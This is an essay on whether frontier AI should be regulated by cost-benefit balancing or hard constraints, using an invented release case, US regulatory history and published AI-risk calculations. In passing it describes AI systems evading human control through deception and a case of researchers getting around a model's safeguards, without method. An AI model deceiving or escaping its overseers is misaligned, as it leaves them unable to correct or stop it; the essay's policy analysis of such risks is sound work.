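# Should Frontier AI Be Regulated by Cost-Benefit Balancing or by Hard Constraints?

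## The choice a regulator faces and the rules for making it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Some of these models may help people cause disasters, or may cause disasters that nobody intended, so a government that regulates them must decide how much risk to accept in exchange for their benefits. It can add up the costs and benefits of each option and choose the one with the best total, or it can set limits that a model must meet however useful it is. The two approaches often lead to similar decisions about everyday harms, but they lead to different decisions about harms that are improbable, catastrophic and irreversible, which include the gravest harms that people fear from frontier AI.

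### Frontier models and the harms at issue

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Foundation models learn from very broad data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. The word "could" matters because nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, and a definition limited to models of proven danger would apply too late. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It concluded that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to be this dangerous. That conclusion is now out of date, at least on cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying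 Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Claude Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

The catastrophic harms at issue are mainly mass-casualty misuse, in which a person uses a model to kill on a large scale, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. The International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned at a summit in Bletchley, England, covers both. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists three headings from the series: malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. A regulator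 can correct course as job losses accumulate, but would have much less opportunity to do so in an engineered pandemic.

Definitions of catastrophe differ on how many people must be harmed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) reserves the word for threats that could kill at least tens of millions. That number is more than 100,000 times higher, so a disaster that kills tens of millions is a catastrophe under either definition. Phillips-Robins also separates catastrophe from existential risk, because a disaster that kills several billion people still leaves survivors who might recover, while extinction does not.

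A harm is irreversible when no feasible later action can undo it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework that applies nearly the same test, covering outcomes whose impact is immediate, or is inevitable because no remedy is feasible. Decisions can also be irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies.

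### What a regulator can decide

A regulator can allow a release, allow it with safeguards, delay it, or refuse it. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic went through roughly all four in about three weeks. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and on June 12 it barred foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and by June 30 it had lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with an extra filter, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

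That same month, the government asked OpenAI, another leading developer, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Outsiders cannot easily tell what rule, if any, guided these decisions. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

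### Putting numbers on danger

Most ways of comparing such options start from expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 has an expected value of minus $10. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that professional risk analysts often use "risk" in this sense, to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is.

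To count deaths and dollars in the same total, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people will each pay an average of $50 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the group will pay $5 million in total to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life. EPA, the American environmental regulator, describes its own figure as an estimate of what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million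 for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

All of this needs probabilities, and some are much better founded than others. Enough people die on the roads each year that statisticians can predict next year's total fairly well. There is no comparable record for AI systems escaping control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the climate, ecosystems and the world economy, which have too many interacting parts for anyone to predict in practice. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines scientists warning the head of an agency that a new technology could do enormous harm. In the scenario, most researchers in the field agree, but none of them can say with any precision how likely the harm is.

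In the extreme case, called deep uncertainty, nobody can give well-founded probabilities for the outcomes. The economist John Maynard Keynes offered the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example. Phillips-Robins argues that the idea fails once somebody has to act, because a person who goes to a restaurant during a disease outbreak has in effect assigned a probability to the danger. That seems right about behaviour, but acting on a probability does not make it well-founded, and a regulator who has to defend a decision in public needs one that is.

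### The candidate rules

Five rules, or families of rules, compete for the job.

- Under cost-benefit balancing, the regulator chooses the option with the largest expected benefits minus expected costs, usually with both in money.
- A feasibility standard is a duty to reduce a risk as far as is possible without closing down the activity. The developer cannot escape a possible reduction by showing that it costs more than it is worth.
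- A risk limit is a stated probability or amount of harm that no option may exceed. Developers of frontier AI more often use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which specified safeguards become mandatory or work must stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that these stand in for risk without expressing how likely or how severe the harm is.
- The precautionary principle is the family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before science has established it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents such rules as one proposal for deciding when important information is missing and the stakes are high. A demanding member of the family is maximin: choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson defends maximin for AI.
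- A prohibition, or red line, is a ban on a kind of system, use or behaviour, without case-by-case weighing. Some prohibitions rest on rights, on the thought that nobody may put others in grave danger without their agreement.

People who ask for "hard constraints" on AI may mean several of these rules. Strictly, a hard constraint is a limit that an option must meet however large its benefits, such as a risk limit or a prohibition. Maximin ranks options and sets no fixed limit, but it can be just as strict in practice. A feasibility standard is harder to classify because it requires a developer to adopt every feasible safeguard, however large the benefits of the activity, but then allows the activity however much danger remains.

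A regulator can combine limits and balancing. It can weigh costs and benefits once for a whole class of cases, then set a limit that applies without further weighing. It can also use both at once. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now-withdrawn British guidance on major chemical hazards, told site operators to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". Below that level, they had to adopt any reasonable safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, which is balancing weighted toward safety.

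### An invented release decision

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the sums easy. A company wants to release a model that will bring society $500 billion of benefit. The release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to 10 million deaths. Spending some months on further safeguards first would halve the risk, but the delay would cost $30 billion. The regulator may let the company release the model now, order the delay and then allow the release, or refuse.

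At $10 million a life, 10 million deaths are a loss of $100 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $100 billion.

| Option | Benefit | Cost of delay | Chance of 10 million deaths | Expected loss | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $500 billion | none | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Delay, then release | $500 billion | $30 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $50 billion | $420 billion |
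| Refuse | none | none | none | none | $0 |

A regulator who balances costs and benefits orders the delay, because $420 billion is the largest total. The choice does not depend on the exact value assigned to a life. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, the totals fall to $358 billion for release now and $399 billion for delay, so delay wins by a wider margin. Balancing is therefore not inherently lax. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, honestly applied, already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk than they do.

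Suppose the regulator works under a risk limit of 1 in 5,000, a figure with a precedent in British policy on industrial accidents. The risk from release now is five times the limit, and the risk from release after the delay is still two and a half times the limit. The regulator must refuse both, and society forgoes an option with an estimated value of $420 billion. The company at least knows that its safeguards must cut the chance of disaster to a fifth of its present level.

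A maximin regulator also refuses, but for a different reason. Immediate or delayed release could cause 10 million deaths, however small the chance, while the worst result of refusal is losing the model. Oddly, if refusal were not an option, the same regulator would have to prefer immediate release to delay, because delay costs $30 billion and doesn't reduce the number of deaths in the worst case. The decision to refuse also depends on the assumption that refusal harms nobody. If the model would have led to a treatment for a deadly disease, the worst case of refusal would include deaths too.

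Under a feasibility standard, the regulator orders the delay because the company can carry it out and still have a product to release, which is all the standard requires. Balancing gives the same answer here, but only because the delay costs fairly little. If the delay cost $60 billion, it would be worth $390 billion against $400 billion for immediate release, so a balancing regulator would allow immediate release, while the feasibility standard would still require the delay. The British test of gross disproportion would probably require it too, since a cost of $60 billion exceeds the $50 billion safety benefit but is hardly grossly disproportionate to it.

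A regulator who starts from rights needs to know who consented to the risk before the totals in the table can settle anything. Most of the 10 million people who might die are not the company's customers or shareholders, and many may never have heard of the model.

Balancing could have produced the limit of 1 in 5,000, though the number can look arbitrary. A 1 in 5,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss is an expected loss of $20 billion. A regulator who thought a typical model was worth about $20 billion to society might set the limit there to avoid arguing over every release. But the limit could then block a model worth $500 billion, even if its benefits exceeded its expected harm. A defender of the limit can answer that if companies could escape it by promising enormous benefits, they would always do so.

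The least certain number in the example is the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If the other numbers stay fixed, including the assumption that delay halves the risk, a balancing regulator allows immediate release when the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 1,700, orders the delay when it is between that and about 1 in 106, and refuses release when it is higher. Gibson and Tang, who doubt that standard cost-benefit analysis suits AI rules, discuss break-even analysis as one alternative. It calculates how likely a disaster must be for a precaution's benefits to equal its costs, which for this delay is about 1 in 1,700.

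But suppose that one competent team of experts puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, another puts it at 1 in 50, and the regulator cannot tell which is right. Balancing leads to immediate release on the lower estimate and refusal on the higher one. A risk limit of 1 in 5,000 doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the model passes on the lower estimate and fails on the higher one. Although the limit looks like a hard constraint, applying it requires the same probability that balancing requires. The maximin regulator refuses whichever team is right, and the feasibility standard still requires the company to delay.

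## How cost-benefit balancing works and what is said against it

American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981, when President Reagan ordered them to, so there is a long record of how the method works in practice. In 1993 President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with *Executive Order 12866*, which still governs the process. It directs agencies to assess the costs and benefits of the available options, including not regulating, and to choose the one with the largest net benefits "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach". Some statutes do, and a few forbid the agency to consider costs at all when it sets a limit. The order also contains an easier test, under which an agency may adopt a rule once it has reasonably determined that the benefits justify the costs, even if the rule is not the best one available.

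Agencies must do the most extensive analysis for rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump revoked the change in January 2025.

### From a baseline to a total

In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10. Supporters of balancing often cite this decision because the cost-benefit analysis favoured a strict limit, and an administration generally hostile to regulation adopted it.

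An analyst begins with a baseline, which is a forecast of what will happen without the rule. Baselines can be badly wrong. In 1982 EPA predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. EPA (1985) raised the forecast by two-thirds, to 35.7 billion, because about 16% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded.

Next come the alternatives. The EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, considered leaving the policy alone, educating drivers, policing the pumps harder, charging for pollution, letting refiners trade permits, and several different lead limits. They then put the effects into money where they could. Refiners had used lead since the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane, so nearly the whole cost of the rule was extra refining, which the team estimated with a model of the industry.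 These were the main estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars:

| Effect of the 0.10-gram limit | Estimate for 1986 |
|---|---|
| Extra refining | $608 million cost |
| Less medical care and remedial schooling for children | $600 million benefit |
| Less vehicle maintenance | $914 million benefit |
| Better fuel economy | $187 million benefit |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | $222 million benefit |
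| Net benefit | about $1.3 billion |

New studies also linked lead to high blood pressure in men. Counting this effect would have added about $5.9 billion in benefits, but EPA declined to rely on the studies until other scientists had time to examine them. The rule's benefits exceeded its costs even without this effect or any value for children's health, because the savings on car maintenance alone were greater than the cost of refining. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985), an article in the agency's magazine, reported a forecast that the standard would spare 172,000 children from ill effects in 1986. The table counts only the medical and schooling costs for these children.

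The lead rule therefore shows balancing working well, but in a rather easy case. The evidence was also unusually good, partly because EPA had been restricting lead since 1973. As refiners used less of it, average blood lead in a national health survey fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, which let the economists measure the relation between lead in petrol and lead in blood. Nobody could have done the same analysis in 1973. A regulator facing a one-time, irreversible harm never gets the equivalent of those later surveys.

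### Discount rates and Circular A-4

Many regulations cost money now and prevent harm later. To compare the two, analysts discount future amounts, shrinking them by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises agencies, explains how in its guidance, Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, it tells agencies to show results at 3% a year, roughly the rate at which people trade present for future consumption, and at 7%, roughly the return on private investment.

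The choice of discount rate can determine the result. In the invented release decision, a delay costing $30 billion halved an expected loss of $100 billion. Suppose the disaster, if it came, would come ten years after release. The $50 billion of avoided loss is then worth about $41 billion today at 2%, $37 billion at 3% and $25 billion at 7%, so the delay is worth its cost at the two lower rates but not at 7%. If the disaster would come fifty years after release, the delay is not worth its cost at any of the three rates.

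In November 2023 OMB revised the circular. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the revision lowered the discount rate to 2%, advised agencies on analysing who gains and who loses, and explained when they could count effects outside the United States. All of these would matter to a rule on frontier AI, whose benefits might include preventing deaths abroad or decades from now. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, a 2025 article, identifies several parts of the revision that appeared to contradict one another.

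*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts that the new text applied to proposed rules from March 2024, and that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Two months later Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also restored the 1992 edition of a companion circular on discounting in federal programmes. Agencies are again using discount rates of 3% and 7%. The return to these rates sharply reduced the calculated value of preventing a distant catastrophe, although the catastrophe's likelihood and severity had not changed.

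### Review by the White House and the courts

An agency sends a significant draft rule, with its analysis, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the Office of Management and Budget. OIRA makes the final decision on which rules count as significant. According to the Center for Effective Government, it has 90 days to review a draft, with one possible extension of 30 days. It can ask for changes or return the draft, and how often it does so depends heavily on who runs it. John Graham, its head under President George W. Bush, returned 14 drafts in 2001. Over the longer run, agencies have withdrawn about 6% of rules during review, and OIRA has formally returned fewer than 1%. Staff settle most disagreements by negotiation.

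The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which somebody usually challenges in court. Federal law forbids agencies to act in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. An agency must give a reason for each important choice in its analysis, such as a discount rate or a model. Judges will often accept a contestable reason, but agencies cannot be sure how strict a court will be. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a financial regulator's rule on data collection, although the regulator had not put a number on the rule's value in preventing future crises. The court said the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Two years earlier the same court had thrown out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder votes, largely because it thought the Commission had assessed the economic effects badly.

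### More lives for the same money

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, defends cost-benefit balancing in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). He argues that officials and voters respond to vivid dangers and organised groups, and that they would have a better basis for debate if they had an account of the likely consequences. They would also have to consider the harm that regulation does. If a rule delays a useful drug, or drives people from a hazardous product to a worse substitute, the resulting deaths should count as much as the deaths the rule prevents.

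Another argument for balancing is that a large sum spent to save a few lives could have saved many more elsewhere. Tammy Tengs, John Graham and others provided the most famous evidence for this in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They gathered published estimates for 587 American measures and calculated what each cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

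| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

In a follow-up, Tengs and Graham took 185 of these measures and asked what the same money could achieve if it were moved to its best uses. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reports that the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, and that reallocation could have doubled the years saved. Tengs and Graham estimated the gain at 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called the failure to save them "statistical murder".

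But much of the money was never being spent. The law professor Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, went back to the original studies and found that EPA had put into effect only 11 of the follow-up's 90 environmental measures. Tengs stated that the follow-up assumed zero implementation for just 20 of all 185 measures. So on Heinzerling's count, it treated at least 59 rules that no agency had issued as at least partly in force. EPA had never proposed the most expensive item in the first study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, so cancelling it would free no money for vaccinations.

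This makes the figure of 60,200 lives unusable. The wide spread in costs is harder to dismiss, although the calculation counted only lives saved, which is unfair to environmental rules that also prevent illness and protect wildlife. EPA had rejected many of the extravagant measures because they cost more than they were worth, so balancing was already achieving some of what its advocates wanted. There is also no fund through which savings from one measure could pay for another. If an AI company avoids an expensive safety test, the money stays with the company instead of going to a clinic.

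### Pricing, discounting and the people who bear the risk

*Pricing the Priceless* (Ackerman and Heinzerling, 2002), the most widely cited attack on the method itself, begins with the pricing of lives. Economists infer the value of a statistical life mostly from the extra wages that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, which is weak evidence of what a government owes to people who never agreed to a danger. The usual reply is that every safety decision puts some value on a life, whether or not anyone writes it down. An agency that rejects one rule at $5 million per life saved and adopts another at $50 million has valued lives inconsistently and hidden the fact. This is a good argument for stating the value explicitly, but it does not show that the labour-market figure is the right one. That figure is drawn from small individual risks, and applying it to a disaster that kills millions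 of people at once is a long extrapolation.

Critics argue that discounting makes the future look trivial. At 7%, a death fifty years from now counts for about 3% of a death today. Defenders answer that discounting money but not lives would be worse. An agency that did so could always save more people by investing its budget and acting a year later, and the same reasoning would apply the next year, so it would never act. This argument works for dangers that can still be reduced after the wait, but if waiting lets an irreversible disaster happen, the invested money can no longer prevent it.

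Adding up costs and benefits also leaves out who is harmed and who benefits. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that balancing lets an agency approve a plan that enriches one group by endangering another, provided the gains are large enough. Economists usually answer that government should make the total benefit as large as possible and use taxes to share it fairly. But the agency that approves the plan has no power to order that transfer, and no transfer can compensate people who die. Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to consider distributive effects and equity, and the 2023 circular advised them on how to do so, but an agency can satisfy the order by writing a single paragraph about them.

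Benefits that nobody can put into money tend to drop out of the comparison. The order requires agencies to consider them, so the dispute is over practice. In the 1980s EPA reviewed 15 of its own analyses and found that only 6 gave a complete account of net benefits in money. The necessary science was often missing. Funding was not the obstacle, since the average analysis cost $685,000, about 0.1 percent of what a major rule costs over five years. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn later found that only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 quantified at least some costs and some benefits.

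An agency can also stop counting a benefit that it knows how to count. A large part of the measured benefits of American regulation has long come from cleaner air, mainly because fewer people die early from fine particles. In January 2026, in its analysis of a rule on pollution from new gas turbines, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone, though it still reported the costs to industry in dollars. It argued that its earlier estimates had suggested more precision than the science could support. OIRA had already told agencies in May 2025 to avoid pricing greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it. A defender of balancing can fairly call this a departure from the method, since an agency that is uncertain about a benefit should give a range rather than no figure. But the critics had warned that agencies would set a precise cost beside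 an unpriced benefit and that readers would treat the benefit as zero.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos was a much harder case for the method than lead. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned most products containing it. The agency expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The average of roughly $2 million to $5 million a life does not look outrageous, but the cost varied widely by product. EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save three lives, or at least $43 million a life. For asbestos shingles, the cost was at least $72 million a life.

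In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act then required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared a near-total ban with no further action, without working out what intermediate measures would cost or how many lives they would save. It also had not properly examined the substitutes, although brakes made without asbestos might stop cars less well and some replacement materials might themselves cause cancer. The judges also insisted that EPA discount lives as well as costs. They observed that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans over the same period as EPA expected to save by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

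The court balanced well when it asked about brakes and when it required a better defence of the pipe ban than an average across all the bans. The ruling's consequences are harder to defend. Requiring an agency to estimate the cost of every less burdensome option for every product has no obvious stopping point, and EPA did not use this power to ban another existing chemical until after Congress had rewritten the law. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so discounting also greatly reduced the estimated benefits. Heinzerling notes that Tengs and Graham later used the overturned bans as examples of wasted money in their follow-up.

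Congress changed the test in 2016. EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and if it does, must regulate until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency considers cost when choosing how to regulate. In March 2024 EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to stop using it. Industry groups sued, and the case went to the same appeals court. EPA told the court in June 2025 that it intended to reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan in July. The rule therefore stayed in place and the lawsuit could proceed, thirty-six years after the first ban.

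### Whether the analysis could block a frontier AI rule

A federal rule on frontier AI would be more like the rules on asbestos than those on lead. Its costs to industry would be large and fairly visible, and its benefits would mostly be disasters avoided. Even so, the record so far suggests that cost-benefit analysis is unlikely to block such a rule, provided the president wants it.

The agency that writes the rule is the first possible obstacle. Research on past rulemaking suggests that economic analysis rarely determines an agency's decision, and staff often write it after they have settled the policy. An agency that wanted to regulate AI could probably use break-even analysis to produce a passable case without estimating the chance of catastrophe. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefits of a $600 million rule match its cost when it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills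 10 million people by about 1 in 167,000. Officials could then debate whether a reduction that small was plausible, which is easier than debating the exact danger. Published dollar estimates of AI risk could inform that debate, though they vary enormously.

Other departments and AI companies could dispute the numbers while the rule was in draft, but they would hardly need to. A company with access to the White House can ask directly for a weaker rule, and lobbyists seldom have much expertise in this kind of analysis.

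OIRA has the expertise, but it works for the president. Its former officials describe "getting rolled", meaning that political judgement overrode their technical objections. OIRA has most influence on narrow, technical rules with detailed analyses, where officials can use the numbers to show that a somewhat weaker or stronger standard would be better. An AI rule might be of that kind if Congress told an agency to set, for instance, a security standard for model weights. A broad duty to prevent catastrophe would leave OIRA with little to recalculate, and an administration opposed to such a rule could use a weak analysis as a respectable reason to drop it.

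Rules can also be challenged in court, where ordinary administrations have won about 70% of the time. Most challenges are decided on procedure or legal authority, and few reach the substance of the economic analysis. Sunstein has argued that courts should uphold a $600 million rule against financial crises even if the agency cannot quantify how far it reduces the risk, because a crisis would be so costly. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI catastrophe, though judges may find a financial crisis more believable because they have lived through one.

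In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that tried to regulate frontier models under an old, general law would now be more vulnerable to a challenge to its authority than to a challenge to its cost-benefit calculations. In February 2025, President Trump extended OIRA's review to most independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had been exempt. The return to the 2003 circular gives distant harms less weight.

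The most serious new obstacle is a January 2025 order from Trump. It told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one, and required the total cost of new regulations that fiscal year to be well below zero once repeals were counted. This is a hard constraint on the cost of regulating, so an AI rule could fail it even if the rule's benefits far exceeded its costs. The practical effect may be limited, because the order exempts national security rules, and an administration would probably describe a rule on dangerous models as one. A looser cap in Trump's first term also changed little. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined from those years would probably have gone ahead without the cap.

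An administration can also avoid cost-benefit review entirely. Executive Order 12866 defines a regulation as an agency statement "of general applicability and future effect". A directive to one company about one model, such as the restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026, does not appear to fit that definition, so the government could impose and lift it within three weeks without a cost-benefit analysis.

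## Cost-benefit calculations for advanced AI

Cost-benefit analyses of advanced AI can lead to very different recommendations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones concluded that society could usually justify spending at least 1% of GDP every year to make AI less likely to wipe out humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that people alive today would gain from launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, even if it was very likely to kill them all. Neither paper gives any weight to future generations in its main results.

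The two papers address different questions, so a person could accept both by spending heavily on safety and still launching early. But each paper's advice reverses when a few inputs change, and several of those inputs are judgements that cannot be settled with data.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for about ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. Safety spending lowers this risk, and if the disaster does not happen, the person lives out a normal life.

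Write x for spending on safety, c for consumption, δ for the risk of extinction and V for the value in money of the rest of a person's life. Another dollar of safety is worth buying as long as the fall in δ, multiplied by V, comes to more than a dollar. At the best level of spending the two are equal, and multiplying both sides by x/c gives:

x/c = η × δ × V/c

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. So the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal η times the risk times the value of life, measured in years of consumption.

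For a cautious estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that spending 1% more reduces it by a relative 0.01%, an elasticity of 0.01. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the elasticity, the risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Jones takes this to support spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

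The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness of spending with diminishing returns. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
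| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

For comparison, Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mainly because a low risk coincided with spending that did little to reduce it. Jones's rule of thumb is that optimal spending is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years of spending (10), and what people would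 pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3 in the baseline and 0.3 with an extinction risk of 0.1%.

This rule seems to contain a mistake. Ten years of spending achieve more than one year, but they also cost ten times as much, and the model includes only one year of the cost. In the baseline result, a person gives up 15.8% of consumption for ten years, or about $88,000, to reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. If the model included all ten years of cost, the baseline product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The cautious estimate of 1.8% would become 0.18% a year, which is still about $50 billion in the United States.

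Heavy spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher. With the cost corrected, the model gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year for an extinction risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, though it is unclear whether such estimates mean much.

Shulman and Thornley make the general case for spending more on catastrophes without this model, using the methods that agencies already apply to ordinary safety rules. A programme that lowered the risk of a disaster killing every American by 0.1 percentage points would prevent about 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million each, it would be worth up to $3.4 trillion, without counting anyone abroad or anyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley leave out future people because an argument that gave them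 full weight would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, and a democratic government could not act on it. They think ordinary balancing would deliver almost as much protection and that voters could accept it. Their argument is persuasive about the value of reducing the risk, but it depends on finding programmes that reduce the risk by such amounts.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

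Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks whether to run the risk at all, and how large a risk would be worth taking, if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and also on whether AI helps people live longer. Jones finds that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a result he describes as surprising.

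A simplified calculation shows why, using illustrative numbers rather than Jones's own. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and a year of life at today's living standard is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, which is roughly what valuing a life at $10 million implies. Suppose also that AI would permanently multiply consumption by ten.

| Curvature of utility | Highest acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also doubles remaining life |
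|---|---|---|
| 1 (extra consumption loses value slowly) | 34% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 (extra consumption loses value fast) | 10% | 55% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above about 18%, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a year of life. The calculation puts no such limit on the value of extra years, and doubling the length of life raises the acceptable risk above 50% at every curvature in the table.

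### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Life extension is the main benefit in Bostrom's paper. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

The basic calculation takes one line. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 divided by 0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If the launch carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

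(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

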